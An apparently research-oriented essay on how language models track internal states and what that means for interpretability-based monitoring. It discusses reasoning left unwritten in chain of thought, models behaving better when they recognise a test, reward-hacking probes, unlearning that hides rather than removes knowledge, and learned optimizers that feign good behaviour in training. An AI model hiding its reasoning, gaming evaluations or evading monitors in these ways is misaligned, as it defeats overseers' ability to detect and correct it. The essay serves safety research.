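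A monitor should be able to read the most from a model that steps states forward, and probes could identify nearly every intersection in the random-walk taxi network. If a model uses parallel composition, a monitor that reads only shallow layers will miss most states, since the number of states a probe could read in the permutation networks roughly doubled with each layer. If a model uses heuristics, a monitor may report a provisional state. At layer 2 of Othello-GPT, it would sometimes have reported discs as flipped when they were not. A model that retrieves facts on demand may have no record to read until someone asks about them, as probes of CodeLlama suggested.

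### Forecasting failures that tests miss

An ordinary test draws examples like those in training and counts the errors. Suppose a model always fails on a certain kind of input, which makes up only one in 10,000 examples. A test with 1,000 examples has about a one in ten chance of including any, and a single failure would look like a stray error. Someone who knows the mechanism can write these inputs directly. Tang and colleagues did so with the remove tag, by working out which stories should defeat it. Even a test with a million stories won't reveal that the model confuses two objects with the same name, such as two pills, if every object in the test has its own name.

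Such a forecast can still be wrong if another part of the network corrects the predicted mistake. Llama-3.1-70B almost always listed an object that someone had removed and then put back, although the remove tag should have suppressed it. Conversely, Leela's later layers overrode winning sacrifices that the network had already found, so a forecast based on its look-ahead alone would have overestimated its play. Forecasts are most reliable when no other part of the network can compensate for or override the mechanism, which researchers can check by switching the mechanism off.

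Knowing how errors arise also helps with extrapolation. In Yiu's error model, the exponent includes a term that grows with the square of the number of steps, so late steps go wrong more often than early ones. For illustration, let accuracy after d steps be

exp(−0.01d − 0.0007d²).

A 10-step test would give 84% accuracy. Extrapolating from that result with a constant error rate per step would predict 43% accuracy at 50 steps, but the formula gives 11%.

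Yiu also found that tools raised accuracy on a permutation task from 17–42% to 76–94%. Training the models further on reasoning of the ideal length added less than three percentage points, and Yiu takes this as evidence that the architecture limits accuracy. That seems too strong a conclusion from one kind of training, especially since Rahmani's code world model got much further on a similar task when given the program's lines.

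### How much reasoning stays unwritten

Developers often oversee an AI agent by having another model read its actions and its written reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The second model can't see any reasoning that the agent doesn't write down. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening.

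OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for causes with two indirect measures. One is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and the other is how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase that control. Unwritten reasoning improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For N tokens,

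perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ)),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that lower perplexity correlates with more unwritten reasoning. One plausible reason is that ordinary text often gives a result without the steps behind it, so a model can predict the result well only by working through those steps internally. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, and the correlation doesn't separate the effect of perplexity from that of size.

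Recent models fit the trend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a press report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer. If so, it can do more serial computation before writing each token, which would allow more of both stepping and parallel composition.

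These measurements don't show which mechanism the models use. A model that solves a four-step problem without writing out its work may have taken all four steps, merged some of them, or recalled likely answers and chosen among them. The more of this work a model does without writing it out, the more overseers have to rely on its activations.

### Editing what the network goes on to use

Changing an internal state alters a model's behaviour only if later computation uses that state. Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the newline contained information about the coming rhyme, yet the rhyme hardly ever changed when Ma and Rui replaced those activations. An overseer who found the rhyme there with a probe and tried to edit it would rarely have changed the rhyme the model wrote.

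An edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more effect. Models sometimes represent the fact that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from Sonnet 4.5's activations, which raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. Later computation evidently used the edited activations, and the original 0% rate had probably depended in part on the model recognising the test. Side effects could also explain some of the rise, since subtracting a direction may disturb unrelated computation.

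Researchers can sometimes steer a model without training a special direction. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so researchers can steer the model by adding that vector themselves. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that well-chosen neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did.

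They also studied "unlearning", which trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge, here about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. The remove tag in the box stories is similar, because it lowers an object's score but leaves the object in the text, where attention can still find it. Someone who tested such an edit only with the question it blocks would conclude that it had worked. If a model fetches facts on demand, a better test is to ask for the same fact in several other ways.

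### Reading activations as text

A probe looks for one fact that the researcher chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool with no such list. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation vector h into a written description. The second, R, turns the description back into a vector. Training makes

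R(V(h)) ≈ h,

so the description has to carry enough information to rebuild the activations.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but the researchers found that in three Claude models the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without writing that it did, and other methods supported these findings. AI agents with the tool also did better than baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

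The tool's output could mislead because V is itself a capable language model. Given a vector that encodes only "Dallas", it might write about Texas, just as a powerful probe can work out a fact that the network never computed. R could also learn to use wording in a way that a human reader would misunderstand, just as a reader could misread the Catalan numbers that Levy and colleagues stored with ten added to each.

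Lindsey reports that turning activations into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. It has found it harder to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which is one reason it now focuses on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

Other tools are used to find the intermediate results of a calculation, such as Texas when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads concepts from a layer by estimating how small changes there would affect the output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions add mostly noise to this average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, makes an estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups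 that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, this version found intermediate results more reliably. It still uses a single linear map at each layer, so it would miss anything that a layer stores only in nonlinear form, such as whether each disc is black or white in Othello-GPT.

A tool can read a plan only after the model has formed it. If a model picks a rhyme two words before the end of a line, there is no planned rhyme to find in its activations at the newline. And if a model works out the contents of a box only when asked, an overseer may have to ask a copy of the model and read the activations at that point.

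A monitor doesn't always need to decode a model's whole plan or world state, though. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Such a probe may catch the model cheating even if nobody can decode its plan. The probe could stop working if a model learned to cheat without producing the signal.

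### Training a network to keep a consistent state

Training influences which mechanism a network learns, as the permutation experiments showed, so developers could try to favour mechanisms that are easier to predict and read. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* offers one way to do this. While a transformer learns to predict tokens, a small second network g learns to predict the transformer's next internal state. If hₜ is the transformer's final-layer vector at position t, then

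ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

is the prediction of the next vector from the current one and the next token. The training loss is

L = L_token + λ₁ · distance(hₜ₊₁, ĥₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · KL(hₜ₊₁, ĥₜ₊₁).

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. The second penalises the distance between the real and the predicted vector, and the third penalises differences between the token probabilities that the two vectors would produce. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two penalties. The second term doesn't adjust the target hₜ₊₁, because the network might then reduce the distance by making all its vectors alike. It does adjust hₜ, so hₜ comes to hold the information g needs to predict hₜ₊₁.

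The street grid with corners A to D in a row shows why this should help. A taxi can make the same next moves from B as from C, so next-token prediction alone allows the network to give both corners the same vector. Driving east takes the taxi from B to C, where it can go east again, or from C to D, where it can't, so C and D need different vectors. g can't produce both from the same vector and the same move, so the penalty pushes the network to give B and C different vectors.

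The paper proves the general version of this argument. If both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the past that is useful for predicting the future. One can read the next-token probabilities from hₜ, pick a token, use g to find the next vector, and repeat until the text ends.

The theorem allows two routes to the same corner to produce different vectors, since a vector that stored the entire route would also satisfy it. Any pressure to give them the same vector has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the limited size of g. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, perfect training would rule out distinction errors but leave compression errors possible.

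The researchers tested the method on random taxi routes through Manhattan. They compared it with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several coming tokens at once:

| Training | Compression score | Valid routes | Valid routes with 75% detours | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% | 160 |
| Several tokens | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95% | 58 |
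| Next latent state | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% | 53 |

Next-latent prediction gave the best compression score, though still well short of 1. On detours, it only matched multi-token prediction. Ordinary training also did much better than in the original taxi study, where 51% of routes with such detours were valid. Here, the networks made six passes through the data instead of one and were tested only on distances they had seen in training.

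The gains were larger on tasks where looking ahead helps. In one, several separate paths lead away from a central node, and the network has to write the path that ends at a given goal. Only the first step, choosing the path, is difficult. Ordinary training supplies the correct earlier nodes, so the network can learn to follow a path without learning to choose one. Networks trained with next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of these problems at all three graph sizes.

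In another task, networks combined numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Networks with ordinary training solved 33% of the problems. Those trained with next-latent prediction solved 55% when they predicted one step ahead during training and 59% when they predicted eight. Networks trained with multi-token prediction solved 57% with eight steps, so the advantage of next-latent prediction nearly disappeared at the longer range.

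The benefit for ordinary language was small. At 1.3 billion parameters, the better next-latent version averaged 59.2% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, and its perplexity on text like its training data was slightly worse (10.88 against 10.52).

None of this makes the transformer itself step a state forward. It does not need g after training. Later positions cannot use hₜ because it comes from the last layer, so the transformer must compute each hₜ from the whole text in a fixed number of layers. Mozer and colleagues describe losses of this kind as steering networks towards functions that combine all the events at once, where such functions exist.

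The small network g, however, does step forward. When researchers ran it ahead to propose tokens for the language model to check, the model accepted almost five at a time on text from books, even though training had covered only two steps of g. In principle, a monitor could use such a network to predict a few tokens beyond what the model has written.

### Asking about hypothetical worlds

If a model predicts text well, people could use it to explore situations that have never occurred. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this as a way to get useful work from powerful models without giving them goals. For example, someone could write the beginning of a web page from a future in which researchers have solved a difficult problem, and let the model continue it. The continuation is useful only if the model generalises soundly to a condition absent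 from its training data.

The model first has to interpret the condition as intended. A page dated 2045 in a collection of older text is most likely fiction, so a good predictor might continue it as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues worried in particular that a model might infer that a powerful AI had written the page and then predict what that AI would write, including anything harmful. Karvonen's chess network may have shown a harmless version of this problem when it played badly after random openings, which resemble weak players' games.

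The model also has to work out what follows from the condition, and how well it does this depends on the mechanism. A network with a correct update rule can start from an unusual state and keep applying the rule. Heuristics that fit the usual course of events may give a fluent but wrong answer. Similarly, taxi networks that had learned only shortest routes failed when they had to take detours. Retrieval will find whatever the text states about the hypothetical world but may not derive what it leaves out.

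A correct update rule doesn't help when a hypothetical changes the rule itself. Chawla and colleagues' networks, which had trained on two sets of Othello rules, could switch between them, and researchers could steer the networks from one set to the other. A question about a third set would test whether a network can build a new update rule from a description, which is harder than choosing between two it has already learned.

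### Look-ahead and objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, raised the concern that training might produce a network that runs a search of its own. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Such a network would choose

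a* = argmaxₐ U(a),

where U is its internal objective. Training rewards the network according to some other measure R and sees only its choices. If U and R favour the same choices throughout training, nothing corrects the difference between them. In a new situation, the network could then pursue U competently against its developers' wishes, which may do more harm than a clumsy mistake. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, in which a network understands that it is in training and behaves well for the time being to protect its objective.

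Look-ahead alone does not show that a network has such an objective. Look-ahead means that information about future moves or words affects the present output, and a network can need that information just to predict what someone else will do. To predict where a chess player will move a knight, it helps to represent the checkmate the player is hoping for. Haiku's target word "rabbit" applies to one line, and the next couplet will need a different word. In Leela, other computation overrides some of the moves that look-ahead supports, so even there no single search determines the choice.

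The Sokoban network is the closest thing to an example, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, a term from the 2019 paper. Training penalised every step, but the network favours whichever route connects first. This difference could reflect a separate objective or just a rule of thumb for choosing routes. To show that there is an objective, researchers would need to find where the network represents the value of its plans, change those values, and see the plans change to match on many levels. The team's 2024 probe for such values failed.

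The absence of internal look-ahead would not be fully reassuring either. A model can still search in its written reasoning or with tools, one forward pass at a time, and a set of learned shortcuts can repeatedly lead to the same bad outcome without any internal search.

### Safer in which respect?

A correct update rule is the most reliable mechanism for unusual combinations of familiar events, and it gives a monitor the most to read. But an error in one state carries into every later state, and so does any edit, whether an overseer or an attacker makes it. A model that uses retrieval can return to the original text for each question, so a mistake in one answer need not affect the next. However, it keeps no running record to inspect.

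Parallel composition can be exact and fast, but it may skip the intermediate states an investigator would want to see after an accident. Heuristic rules probably limit how far ahead a network can compute, which gives some protection against hidden plans. These rules are also the hardest mechanism to trust in rare conditions, because each has its own exceptions that testers have to find one by one.

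Developers who mainly fear accidents in unusual conditions therefore have a reason to train for consistent states. But next-latent prediction improved look-ahead as well as consistency, so developers should be more wary of such training if their main fear is hidden planning.
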